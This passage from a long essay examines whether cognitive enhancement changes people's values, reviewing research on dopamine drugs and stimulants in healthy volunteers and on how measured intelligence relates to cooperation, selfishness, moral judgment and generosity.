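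On this account, the Dutch man's doctors were right to ask him with the stimulation off. If he had always prized his independence, his choice to be able to move was authentic, but that doesn't make his manic desires authentic too. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu allow that a change caused directly by stimulation can be authentic if the patient consented because she wanted that change. Their example is a woman with anorexia who has the treatment to stop wanting to be so thin. The Dutch man, however, presumably wanted to be able to move and accepted mania as a side effect. If he had been careful with money all his life, his consent would explain why he put up with the desire to spend, but his earlier values wouldn't explain the desire itself.

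This account is difficult to apply because switching off the stimulation didn't restore the man he had been before Parkinson's disease. It left him bedridden, and the disease may also have altered his outlook. Doctors would need to know what he had cared about over many years, perhaps from his family or from decisions he had made while well. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill put less weight on a patient's history. They think someone can express her true self by breaking with her past, as when treatment frees her from compulsions that have dominated her life. When a patient's values are unstable, they suggest favouring the set that most people would regard as reasonable. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu worry that this would let doctors impose conventional values on patients in the name of authenticity.

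Knowing where a desire came from can change how a person regards it. In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that people give their feelings personal meaning by explaining them through beliefs, intentions and past experience, and that explaining them through brain chemistry can remove that meaning. She describes Sam, whose depression improved on Prozac but who also lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos. He had cultivated and defended that style for years, and now it seemed to him like part of an illness. Tom could be relieved to learn that his urge to gamble came from a pill, and this might help him disown it. But someone who began to explain all her feelings this way might start to doubt her love for her husband.

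Under the coherence account, a person may change authentically and still lose what she cares about most. If Ana reasoned her way from helping her father to helping as many sick people as possible, and then stopped visiting him, each step might make sense given the values she already had. Gandhi's pills raise the same difficulty, since he takes each one for a reason he already recognises. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu accept that a person could eventually replace all her values in this way. By their standard, the Gandhi who carries out the massacre might count as more authentic than a gambler whose doctor could end his craving by lowering the dose.

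## Healthy people who take stimulants to think better

The Parkinson's patients took dopamine drugs to help them move, and their new desires were a side effect. Many healthy students and office workers take drugs that also act on dopamine because they hope to think better. The main ones are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake. Controlled trials of these drugs in healthy volunteers are the nearest thing to an experiment on someone like Ana, because the volunteers start with normal emotions and attachments and researchers can compare the drug with a placebo.

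### Small gains

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. It covered only the short-term effects of a dose, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores normally vary.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | 95% confidence interval | Abilities that clearly improved |
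|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), self-control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. That would equal about 3 points on an IQ scale, although these weren't IQ tests.

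Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine doesn't improve cognition, which seems too strong a conclusion. Amphetamine's estimated effect is the same as methylphenidate's, but it comes from fewer studies with very mixed results, so the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a gain twice the estimate. The other estimates may be too high, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that didn't report enough data, and many of those had found no effect.

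Other meta-analyses also found small effects. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) put modafinil's overall effect at 0.10. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* covered 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants. It found modest gains and signs that journals had favoured positive results on memory.

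Easy tests may hide some of the benefit, because healthy people have little room to improve on them. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, volunteers taking modafinil clearly did better on the hardest stages of memory and problem-solving tests.

Even so, we can't infer from these doses what a large enhancement would do. The strong amplification that Benson-Tilsen discusses starts at around 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, nearly ten times methylphenidate's overall effect. A gain that large might change people's final ends even if a gain of 3 points did not.

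### How dopamine changes what seems worth the effort

People might get more done on these drugs because they are more willing to work, even if they think no better. Two experiments in the Netherlands tested this, each with 50 healthy volunteers. On separate days, the volunteers took methylphenidate, a placebo, or sulpiride, which acts on one type of dopamine receptor. They practised a memory task before taking the drug and made choices about mental work afterwards, so the drug couldn't influence those choices by making them better at the task. The researchers also scanned the volunteers' brains to measure how readily they produced dopamine in the striatum.

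In *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits versus Costs*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues offered volunteers a choice between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less. Methylphenidate and sulpiride both made volunteers choose the harder task more often, mainly among those who produced less dopamine.

Suppose Ana can earn €20 by marking exam papers or €10 by sorting them, and she would pay €12 to avoid the extra effort of marking. The extra €10 isn't enough, so she sorts. If a drug makes money count for 30% more, the extra pay feels like €13 and she marks. She would also mark if the drug made effort count for 25% less, because the effort would then feel like only €9. We can't tell from her choice alone which of these happened. Westbrook and colleagues therefore tracked where people looked while deciding, and concluded that methylphenidate made the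 benefits influence their choices more.

In *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure*, Hofmans, Papadopetraki and colleagues (2020) instead asked the other volunteers to choose between repeating the memory task for €2 and doing as they liked for the same length of time for between €0.10 and €2.20. The volunteers chose to work 38% of the time on the placebo, and more often on methylphenidate. The effect was largest in people who produced more dopamine, the opposite of what Westbrook and colleagues found, possibly because the alternative to hard work was free time rather than an easier task. The volunteers knew that their choices were hypothetical, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what they would actually do.

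Methylphenidate also seems to affect what people learn about rewards. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues tested whether people value a reward less if they had to think hard when they got it (*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*). Methylphenidate reduced how much effort lowered the reward's value. Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 42 volunteers enough sulpiride to block the dopamine D2 receptor (*Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*). Effort influenced how fast people learned on the placebo, but not on sulpiride.

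These experiments show a change in willingness to work, which may or may not be a change in final ends. If Ana dislikes effort only because it tires her for tomorrow, her ends are the same and she is giving that tiredness a different weight. But if she wants an idle evening for its own sake, a drug that makes money matter more to her relative to that evening changes how much of one end she will give up for another, even though she still wants both.

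### When dull work becomes interesting

The sociologist Scott Vrecko interviewed 24 students who used stimulants to study, and published the results in 2013. The students talked more about feelings than about cleverness. *Life context of pharmacological academic performance enhancement among university students* reports that Vrecko grouped what they described into feeling up, drivenness, interestedness and enjoyment. Work that would normally have bored them became absorbing. According to *Enhancement, ethics and society*, their interest narrowed to the work in front of them and excluded what was going on around them.

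The University of Rhode Island reports that, in a placebo-controlled trial, the amphetamine drug Adderall had small, mixed effects on cognition and much larger effects on mood, heart rate and blood pressure. The placebo control matters because people who pay for a pill and expect it to work may exaggerate its effects.

Suppose Ana marks essays only because her pupils need the grades. One day she takes a stimulant before marking 30 essays, and halfway through she learns that the exam has been cancelled and nobody needs the grades any more. Without the drug, she would stop at once. If, on the drug, she still wants to finish the pile, then by Hume's test marking has become partly a final end for her, at least temporarily.

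Ana has started to want a means for its own sake, which is the reverse of what people fear from enhancement. The means may not be fully an end for her, because she might feel driven to continue without enjoying it or thinking it worthwhile. Berridge and Robinson distinguish this kind of "wanting" from liking. The students in Vrecko's study reported both drive and enjoyment.

Students mostly take the drugs to pursue ends they already have. In *Developing expertise, customising sleep, enhancing study practices*, British undergraduates attributed modafinil use to competition for grades and jobs, family expectations and crowded exam timetables. Vargo and Petroczi (2016), in *It was me on a good day*, found that students in England seemed to use such drugs more to manage their feelings about study. A student can therefore reason instrumentally, before she takes the drug, that the best way to get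 a degree is to make herself interested in statistics for a few hours.

### Trying harder and choosing worse

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested whether the drugs help with a problem that requires a systematic approach. In the knapsack task, a player has 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit.

Packing the items worth most per kilogram first is an obvious method that doesn't always give the most valuable load. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth £66 (£11 per kilogram), and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth £50 (£10 per kilogram). Packing the 6 kg item first leaves no room for either of the others. The best load is the two 5 kg items, which are worth £100 together.

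Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each came in four times, at least a week apart. At each visit they took either 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in varying orders. Each time they attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule they had taken.

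On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on the placebo. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt than on the placebo, and about seven more times on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could have been due to chance. Despite the extra work, people found the best load about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and their loads were on average slightly less valuable on the drugs.

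Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average value that each move added, and it fell on all three drugs. Some of that fall is probably due to people making more moves, which lowers the average even if the extra moves do no harm. Someone who reaches 90% of the best value in 20 moves gains an average of 4.5 percentage points per move, but only 3.3 if they spend another seven moves checking their answer. The first full load that people tried is better evidence that the quality of their effort fell. It had fewer items in common with the best load when they were on the drugs, so they seem to have searched less systematically from the start.

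People whose effort was of above-average quality on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa. This result needs to be replicated, partly because the pattern across drugs is odd. People who did relatively well on modafinil usually did so on dextroamphetamine too, but people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do badly on dextroamphetamine, even though the latter two drugs act in similar ways.

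Here the experimenters set the goal, and the drugs made people work harder for it but choose their means slightly less well. In that sense, their instrumental rationality got slightly worse. An observer might have mistaken their greater single-mindedness for efficiency. Elliot had roughly the opposite problem, since he could list good means but still not settle on one. Modafinil improved performance on other hard tests, which suggests that the harm doesn't extend to every difficult problem.

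### What people will pay to spare a stranger pain

None of this shows how the drugs affect concern for other people. The best evidence on that comes from *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), which tested levodopa, the Parkinson's drug, and citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the activity of serotonin, another chemical messenger. Students don't usually take either drug to study.

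In one study, 89 healthy volunteers took citalopram or a placebo. In the other, 86 took levodopa or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money was always for the volunteer, but the shocks, which were mildly painful, were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer carried out one of the choices, and nobody else could find out what the volunteer had chosen.

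Crockett and colleagues fitted a number, κ, to each person's choices. Leaving out an adjustment for people's greater sensitivity to losses, an offer of extra money for extra shocks is worth

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent one. Each person had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. A purely instrumental agent that cared only about its own money and comfort would have a κ of 0 for the stranger.

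On the placebo, people would pay more to prevent a shock to the stranger (44p) than to themselves (35p). Citalopram raised these amounts to 73p and 60p. Over the experiment, people taking it delivered about 30 fewer shocks to themselves and 35 fewer to the stranger than people on the placebo.

Levodopa removed most of the extra concern for the stranger, and people taking it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on the placebo. The evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.040), and levodopa didn't significantly change how much people valued either their own pain or the stranger's when Crockett and colleagues looked at each separately.

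People taking levodopa still gave up money to protect a stranger they would never meet, and they valued the stranger's pain about as much as their own, as a strict utilitarian would recommend. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a step towards ruthlessness. Crockett and colleagues also mention earlier work in which levodopa made people more selfish about money, and a study in which raising dopamine made people dislike inequality more.

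The paper offers two explanations, which differ on whether the drug changed what people wanted. The first is that people may be unsure how much a shock hurts someone else and choose cautiously in case it hurts a lot. This would fit the finding that they decide more slowly for strangers, and that levodopa reduced the delay. If dopamine makes them surer of the other person's pain, it has changed a belief, and they could still care about the stranger as much as before. The second is that learning the shocks will go to someone else signals safety. A stronger dopamine response to that signal could make people pursue the money more eagerly, which looks more like a change in motivation.

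Neither drug changed people's sensitivity to pain or to losses, so citalopram in particular seems to have acted fairly directly on how much they cared about harm. The effect was at least as large as any effect stimulants have on memory, and it didn't depend on better reasoning.

Calming the body doesn't necessarily make people more calculating either. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) gave healthy volunteers propranolol, which slows the heart. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save five. If bodily arousal were what stops people from doing this, propranolol should have made them more willing to do it.

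### Whether motivation is a fair thing to enhance

Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, point out that ethicists usually discuss cognitive and moral enhancement separately. Ethicists tend to assume people will take cognitive enhancers to get ahead, so they worry about cheating and unequal access. They assume moral enhancers will benefit others, so they worry about freedom and whether the resulting good deeds are genuine.

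Pavarini and colleagues argue that the two overlap too much to separate in this way. A longer attention span can improve moral behaviour, for example, and dealing with other people can sharpen thinking. If Ana could concentrate for longer and gave some of that attention to her father, she might listen more patiently to his repeated stories. But a stimulant that fixed her attention on essays could make her forget to phone him.

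In *Reflections on Addiction in Students Using Stimulants for Neuroenhancement*, some users described feeling detached, less sensitive, "more automatic" or more inclined to do their own thing. This is the closest that users come to describing the feared shift toward purely instrumental rationality. Others felt more cheerful and communicative. Interviews can't show how much of either effect came from the drug.

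Pavarini and colleagues report that members of the public find it less wrong to enhance motivation than cognitive skills. Perhaps this is because someone who takes a pill to get started still has to do the work. But being able to work all day without minding could be a bigger advantage than a slightly better memory, so worries about fairness seem to apply at least as much to motivation.

Enhanced motivation could also hide useful information, because boredom is sometimes a sign that a person is spending her life on something she doesn't value. If Ana took a pill whenever marking bored her, she might stay for years in a job that she would otherwise have left. Or she might love teaching and need help only with the marking, in which case the pill would help her do what she cares about. She couldn't tell which was true from her interest while on the drug, because she would probably feel it in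 either case, so she would have to ask herself on a day when she hadn't taken it.

### After months or years

Researchers know almost nothing about whether regular use changes what people want when they are off the drug. Roberts and colleagues found enough data to analyse only short-term effects. *Cognitive Enhancement: Unanswered Questions About Human Psychology and Social Behavior* (Racine, Sattler and Boehlen, 2021) lists changes in intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, among the questions researchers have yet to address. It suggests surveying people before they use an enhancer, shortly afterwards and in the long run.

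A student who enjoys statistics on methylphenidate might come to like it and carry on without the drug, or she might find it duller than before once she stops, or decide that she could never do it unaided. Methylphenidate makes effort count less when people learn the value of rewards, so some of what she learns on it might also persist after it wears off, though nobody has shown this. Addiction is a more familiar danger. Students who take stimulants to study report euphoria, confidence and energy as well as better concentration, and a student who began taking them for her degree could end up wanting the drug for its own sake.

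## People who differ in measured intelligence

Methylphenidate's effect on volunteers was equivalent to about three IQ points. Two adults picked at random differ by about 17 points on average, so ordinary differences between people cover a much wider range than any drug trial. If intelligence moved people towards a purely instrumental attitude, people with higher scores should already be closer to it.

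Some personality questionnaires measure a trait close to that attitude, Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others to get what one wants. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found that intelligence wasn't meaningfully related to Machiavellianism or narcissism. But skilled manipulators have good reason to answer dishonestly, so it helps to look at what people do.

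### Meeting the same partner again

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports experiments in which a total of 792 students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play games for money. In the main version, the experimenters put higher scorers in one session and lower scorers in another, without telling the students why.

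They played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Otherwise they got a new partner.

Higher and lower scorers began by cooperating about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among lower scorers. Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to one kind of mistake. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower scorers were more likely to defect, which won them two extra points but put their partner's future cooperation at risk. The two groups did equally well in a stag hunt, a game in which breaking a successful agreement brings no immediate gain.

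The length of the relationship matters because the benefits of cooperation come mostly in later rounds. Suppose a player is deciding whether to cooperate until their partner defects, or to defect from the start. The partner either cooperates on the same terms or always defects.

| | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 4 | 2 |
| Points from cooperating with a willing partner | 192 | 96 |
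| Points from defecting against a willing partner | 125 | 75 |
| Points lost by trying to cooperate with a constant defector | 13 | 13 |
| Chance of a willing partner needed to make cooperating worthwhile | 16% | 38% |

Cooperating is worth the risk in the longer game even if only one partner in five is willing, but in the shorter game players need to be much more confident that their partner will cooperate. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it increased.

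The higher scorers therefore don't seem to have been kinder. They were also no more likely than the lower scorers to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. The simplest explanation is that both groups wanted points and the higher scorers were better at getting them, as Hume's account would predict. By contrast, students who scored high on agreeableness cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of that difference disappeared with experience.

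A purely instrumental agent would also have cooperated in the longer game, so the experiment can't show whether higher scorers valued their partners. The higher scorers did not, however, exploit people who reasoned less well. In sessions that mixed the two groups, they earned more at first, but payoffs converged by the end. Lower scorers cooperated more in these sessions than they did among themselves.

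The nearest thing to a meta-analysis on this question is Garett Jones's comparison of repeated prisoner's dilemmas run at many universities. Its main result, which Collins quotes in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, is that students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Since Jones compared universities, differences in campus culture could explain part of this.

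Cooperation also depends on what players believe about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players were less trusting of partners they knew had scored lower. Ana could similarly become less cooperative with her old friends because she expects them to make mistakes, even if she cares about them as much as ever.

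### Meeting a stranger once

When a game has no future rounds, a generous player loses money and gains nothing in return. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (*In Search of Homo economicus*, 2014) looked for people who act as simple economic models assume, always taking the most money for themselves. Residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs played several prisoner's dilemmas and several dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Of 446 people, 31 (7%) kept everything every time.

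These 31 participants tended to deliberate before deciding. According to Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Spotted at last*, their IQs averaged about 107, roughly 10 points above everyone else's. Dolan (2014), in *Scientists go looking for an actual ‘Homo economicus’*, adds that they had manipulative personalities and high social and economic status, but weren't impulsive. Another 39 people were almost as selfish, giving away no more than 15% in the dictator games and cooperating at most once. Yamagishi and colleagues found that this second group chose selfishly on impulse, so the two groups behaved similarly but made their decisions differently.

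This is probably the best evidence that intelligence and selfishness go together, but it is easy to read too much into it. If IQs in the two groups averaged 107 and 97 and varied as much as they do in the general population, only about 19% of people with an IQ above 120 would belong to the selfish group. Younger people were also more likely to be in that group, which included 18% of people in their twenties and 5% of those in their forties. Neuroskeptic points out that nobody checked whether its members were more rational in other ways, such as being less influenced by how a question is worded.

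Kanazawa and Fontaine reported a similar result in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013). They had predicted it because they thought more intelligent people would be quicker to grasp that a laboratory game is anonymous and won't be repeated. If so, less intelligent participants may have cooperated more because they played as though their reputations were at stake, even if both groups cared equally about their partners.

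Other experiments have had conflicting results. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, list nine laboratory studies of intelligence and giving. More intelligent people gave less in four, more in three, and neither more nor less in two. Proto and colleagues also describe a one-shot trust game that Stephen Burks and others ran with about 1,000 trainee truck drivers. Drivers with higher scores sent more money to a stranger. When responding, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't. Returning money in a game that won't be repeated is a loss, so these drivers seem to have cared about repaying trust for its own sake.

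### Deciding quickly and deciding slowly

Experimenters can change how long a person thinks, though they can't change the person's IQ. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies suggesting that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. In the best-known ones, people played a public goods game once, and those who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

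If this were right, Ana would have reason to worry, because she now reflects on everything. In 2017, researchers at 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments with about 3,600 people, after publishing their methods and planned analysis. The table gives the extra contribution from people told to hurry, in percentage points.

| People counted | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
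| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who obeyed the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The second row is misleading, because about two thirds of the people told to hurry took more than ten seconds. Suppose that, whatever the instructions, half the players in each group are quick and give 80 cents, and half are slow and give 40. Both groups average 60. If the experimenters drop the slow players from the group told to hurry, its average rises to 80, and hurrying seems to have made people more generous. The replication found no effect when everyone was counted.

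In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. He found about 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, but only in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player later. He proposes that people form a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that deliberation lets them notice when it doesn't. Byrnes rejected a similar theory, that Ana's kindness is a shortcut.

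Kvarven, Myrseth and colleagues (2020) then combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much weaker effect. It depended entirely on six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without those six, none of the other methods, such as time pressure or making people remember something while they decided, had a detectable effect. Rand had argued that some studies failed because too many participants ignored the time limit, but studies with better compliance didn't find larger effects.

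There is now little reason to think that having more time to reason makes people selfish. Telling people to follow their feelings may make them more generous, though some participants may have given more only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. If the effect is real, it depends on what people pay attention to, and someone who thinks for a long time can still pay attention to her feelings.

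### Patience and risk

Thomas Dohmen and three colleagues asked about 1,000 German adults to choose between €100 now and a larger amount a year later, and between a gamble and a sure payment. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2010), they reported that people with higher scores on cognitive tests were more patient and more willing to take risks, even after allowing for income and education.

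The finding about patience has held up fairly well. A 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and impatience, so intelligence accounts for about 5% of the differences in impatience between people. Patience changes how much weight a person gives to the future without determining what she wants from it, so it helps a schemer, but it also helps someone keep a promise or save for her children.

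The finding about risk is less certain. The gamble in Dohmen's experiment offered an even chance of €300 or nothing, and the sure payment rose in steps from nothing to €190. Someone indifferent to risk would prefer the gamble until the sure payment reached €150. Someone confused who answered at random would take the sure payment much more often, and so would look cautious. Ola Andersson and colleagues showed in 2016 that they could make more intelligent people appear either more or less cautious by changing whether random answers looked risky or cautious. The meta-analysis *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) found that more able people were less cautious when choices involved possible gains, but found no link when people could lose money. The link for gains was weaker than some earlier studies had suggested.

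### Harming one person to save several

Moral dilemmas come closer than the games to measuring a purely instrumental attitude, because the games mostly measure selfishness. The dilemmas test whether a person will break a rule against harm whenever doing so produces a better result. But someone might approve of pushing a man off a bridge either because she cares about the five people below or because she doesn't mind harming people.

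Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski separated the two in 2013 by adding dilemmas in which the harm does *not* lead to a better outcome. They assume that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When she doesn't, an aversion to causing harm makes her refuse with probability D. Her chances of refusing are then

(1 − U) × D when the harm would do more good than ill, and

U + (1 − U) × D when it wouldn't.

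Suppose Ana's U is 0.3 and her D is 0.8. She refuses to harm one person for the greater good 56% of the time. If her U rises to 0.5 while her D stays the same, she refuses only 40% of the time. Her aversion to harm is as strong as before, but it determines her choice less often.

In eight studies published in 2021, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned better, or preferred to think things through, favoured utilitarian solutions more but were no less concerned about causing harm. Among findings about intelligence, this one most resembles the weakening of principles that Weber's categories suggest. The resemblance doesn't extend to treating people as mere means to one's own ends, because a stronger utilitarian tendency (U) also makes a person *less* willing to do harm that achieves nothing.

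Approving of sacrifice for the greater good is also only part of being a utilitarian. In 2018, Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures this approval separately from impartial concern for everyone, including distant strangers. The two attitudes were only weakly related in ordinary people, so someone can become more willing to sacrifice one person to save five without becoming more concerned about strangers, or the reverse.

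### What people say they value

In *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports that people with higher cognitive ability endorsed all moral foundations less strongly. Psychologists use "moral foundations" to mean a set of basic concerns that includes care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh, who conducted the study, found the same pattern in two separate samples.

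The study's data best fitted the explanation that analytical thinking weakens people's reliance on moral intuitions. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* points out that the direction of cause is uncertain and that the study didn't measure whether anyone behaved worse. The pattern might also arise because people with lower test scores tend to agree more readily with survey statements, which could make them appear to hold every value more strongly.

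However, Sciencing's *These Personality Traits Correlate With Higher Intelligence* describes a 2024 study in which more intelligent people were more self-directed and benevolent, and less traditional and conformist. The two results may be compatible, because researchers often score values relative to one another. A person can agree less strongly with every moral statement and still rank kindness above obedience. If intelligence weakens stated values at all, Ana's attachment to her father might weaken less than her loyalty to customs she has never had a reason to question.

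### Defending one's own side

A Kantian who expects Ana's ends to improve must assume that she will examine them fairly. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether intelligent people are fairer to views they don't share. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), 1,484 university students judged factual claims that would be more or less welcome depending on, for example, whether they smoked or were religious. Smokers were more sceptical than non-smokers of a claim about the harm of second-hand smoke. Across eight comparisons, students with higher cognitive ability showed almost as much bias as the others.

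In a later experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78% thought the United States should ban it, but when it was American, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. More able students showed the same double standard.

Intelligence helps people avoid some other errors, especially when instructions tell them to set their own opinions aside. Without such instructions, they seem to use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. This tendency makes better reasoning less likely to correct a person's ends, but it also helps protect her existing attachments. For example, if Ana thinks of herself as a loyal daughter, enhancement may make her very good at finding reasons to stay loyal.

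### Precocious children forty years later

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has followed people whose ability was exceptional by age 13. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 of them in middle age, all of whom had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and together the group had 681 patents.

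Both men and women mostly said that their families were central to a meaningful life, so as a group they hadn't given up everything else for achievement. Men put more weight on a high income and a full-time career, while women put more on flexible hours and time for friends and community. They had all been in the top 1% of ability, so ability alone can't explain these differences.

In an earlier report by Lubinski, Benbow and David Schmidt, about 200 participants completed a questionnaire at 13 and again 20 years later, ranking concerns such as knowledge, money, beauty, power, religion and helping others. The value that came first in adolescence was more likely than chance to be at or near the top in adulthood. Many individuals' values changed, but there was no general shift towards a single goal.

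The study shows that exceptional ability is compatible with caring a great deal about one's family, but without a matched group of ordinary children, it can't show how that ability affected these people's values. The participants had also always been clever and had decades to build their lives around their ability, whereas Ana would have to fit new abilities into a life she had already built.

### From differences between people to a change in one person

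Suppose more intelligent people visited their parents less often. Thinking harder might weaken the wish to visit, but more intelligent people are also more likely to move away for university and work, and their parents may be healthier and need them less. Raising someone's intelligence wouldn't change where they already live or how healthy their parents are. Social class could similarly explain a finding that more intelligent people are more generous. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative, and many of them also have higher test scores.

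A person's history can also change how her intelligence affects her trust in others. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) studied cognitive ability and trust in a British sample of 24,140 people. People with higher cognitive ability trusted others more, but Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit*, reports that the link was only half as strong among those who had grown up with economic or family hardship. If that reflects a real effect, the same enhancement could make one person more trusting and barely affect another, because they had learned different things about how people behave.

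Comparing siblings removes many of these differences. In American and British surveys, people with higher scores have slightly smaller families, but this may not mean that they care less about having children. Dolan (2026) explains in *Intelligence and fertility* that the link shrinks or even reverses when researchers compare brothers who have finished having children. Much of the apparent effect of intelligence came from the families people grew up in and the age at which researchers counted their children.

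The largest comparison of this kind for generosity uses Swedish military records. Until the late 1990s, nearly all Swedish men took an ability test at 18 or 19, and Elinder and Erixson linked the scores of 1.2 million of them to tax, voting and vehicle registers. They then compared the brothers in 5,890 twin pairs, adjusting for a psychologist's assessment of each man's personality. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for each additional standard deviation of ability, or 15 IQ points.

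| Behaviour | All men | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting in the 2009 European election | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car in the household | 14% | 13% |

Nearly two thirds of the link with voting and over a third of the link with giving disappeared. The links that remained still associated higher intelligence with less selfish behavior. In a separate survey of 581 men, those with higher scores also described themselves as more altruistic. The version that Elinder and Erixson published in 2025 reaches the same main conclusion, although Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives education an important role alongside intelligence.

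Comparisons between twins can still mislead. The registers identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, so many pairs weren't identical and had different genes. A childhood illness could also have affected both a boy's test score and his later interest in other people. And a man who gives to charity may still hold the purely instrumental attitude, as Elster's donor could. The Swedish figures are good evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people selfish, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes them willing to trade away promises and friendships.

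Studies that follow the same people over time are closer to Ana's case. Elinder and Erixson cite one by Russell James, which followed elderly Americans and found that they gave less to charity as their cognition declined. But decline is the reverse of enhancement, and the illnesses that damage thinking can also damage emotion or make it harder to manage money.

Schooling is the best-tested way to raise intelligence in healthy people. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each extra year adds between one and five IQ points. Two experiments in Africa tested how education affects people's choices. In one, in Malawi, researchers randomly chose girls to receive a year of financial help to stay in secondary school. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that, four years later, the girls who had received the help made more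 internally consistent choices about money, so they had become better at pursuing whatever they wanted.

In Kenya, Pamela Jakiela, Edward Miguel and Vera te Velde (2015) studied young women whose schools had been chosen at random for a scholarship competition. Higher achievement made the women less willing to take money that another player had earned, and more inclined to split money equally. Neither experiment found that the more educated women became more ruthless. But teachers also tell pupils not to take what belongs to someone else, so the Kenyan result may come more from that lesson than from better reasoning.

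## Language models trained to reason

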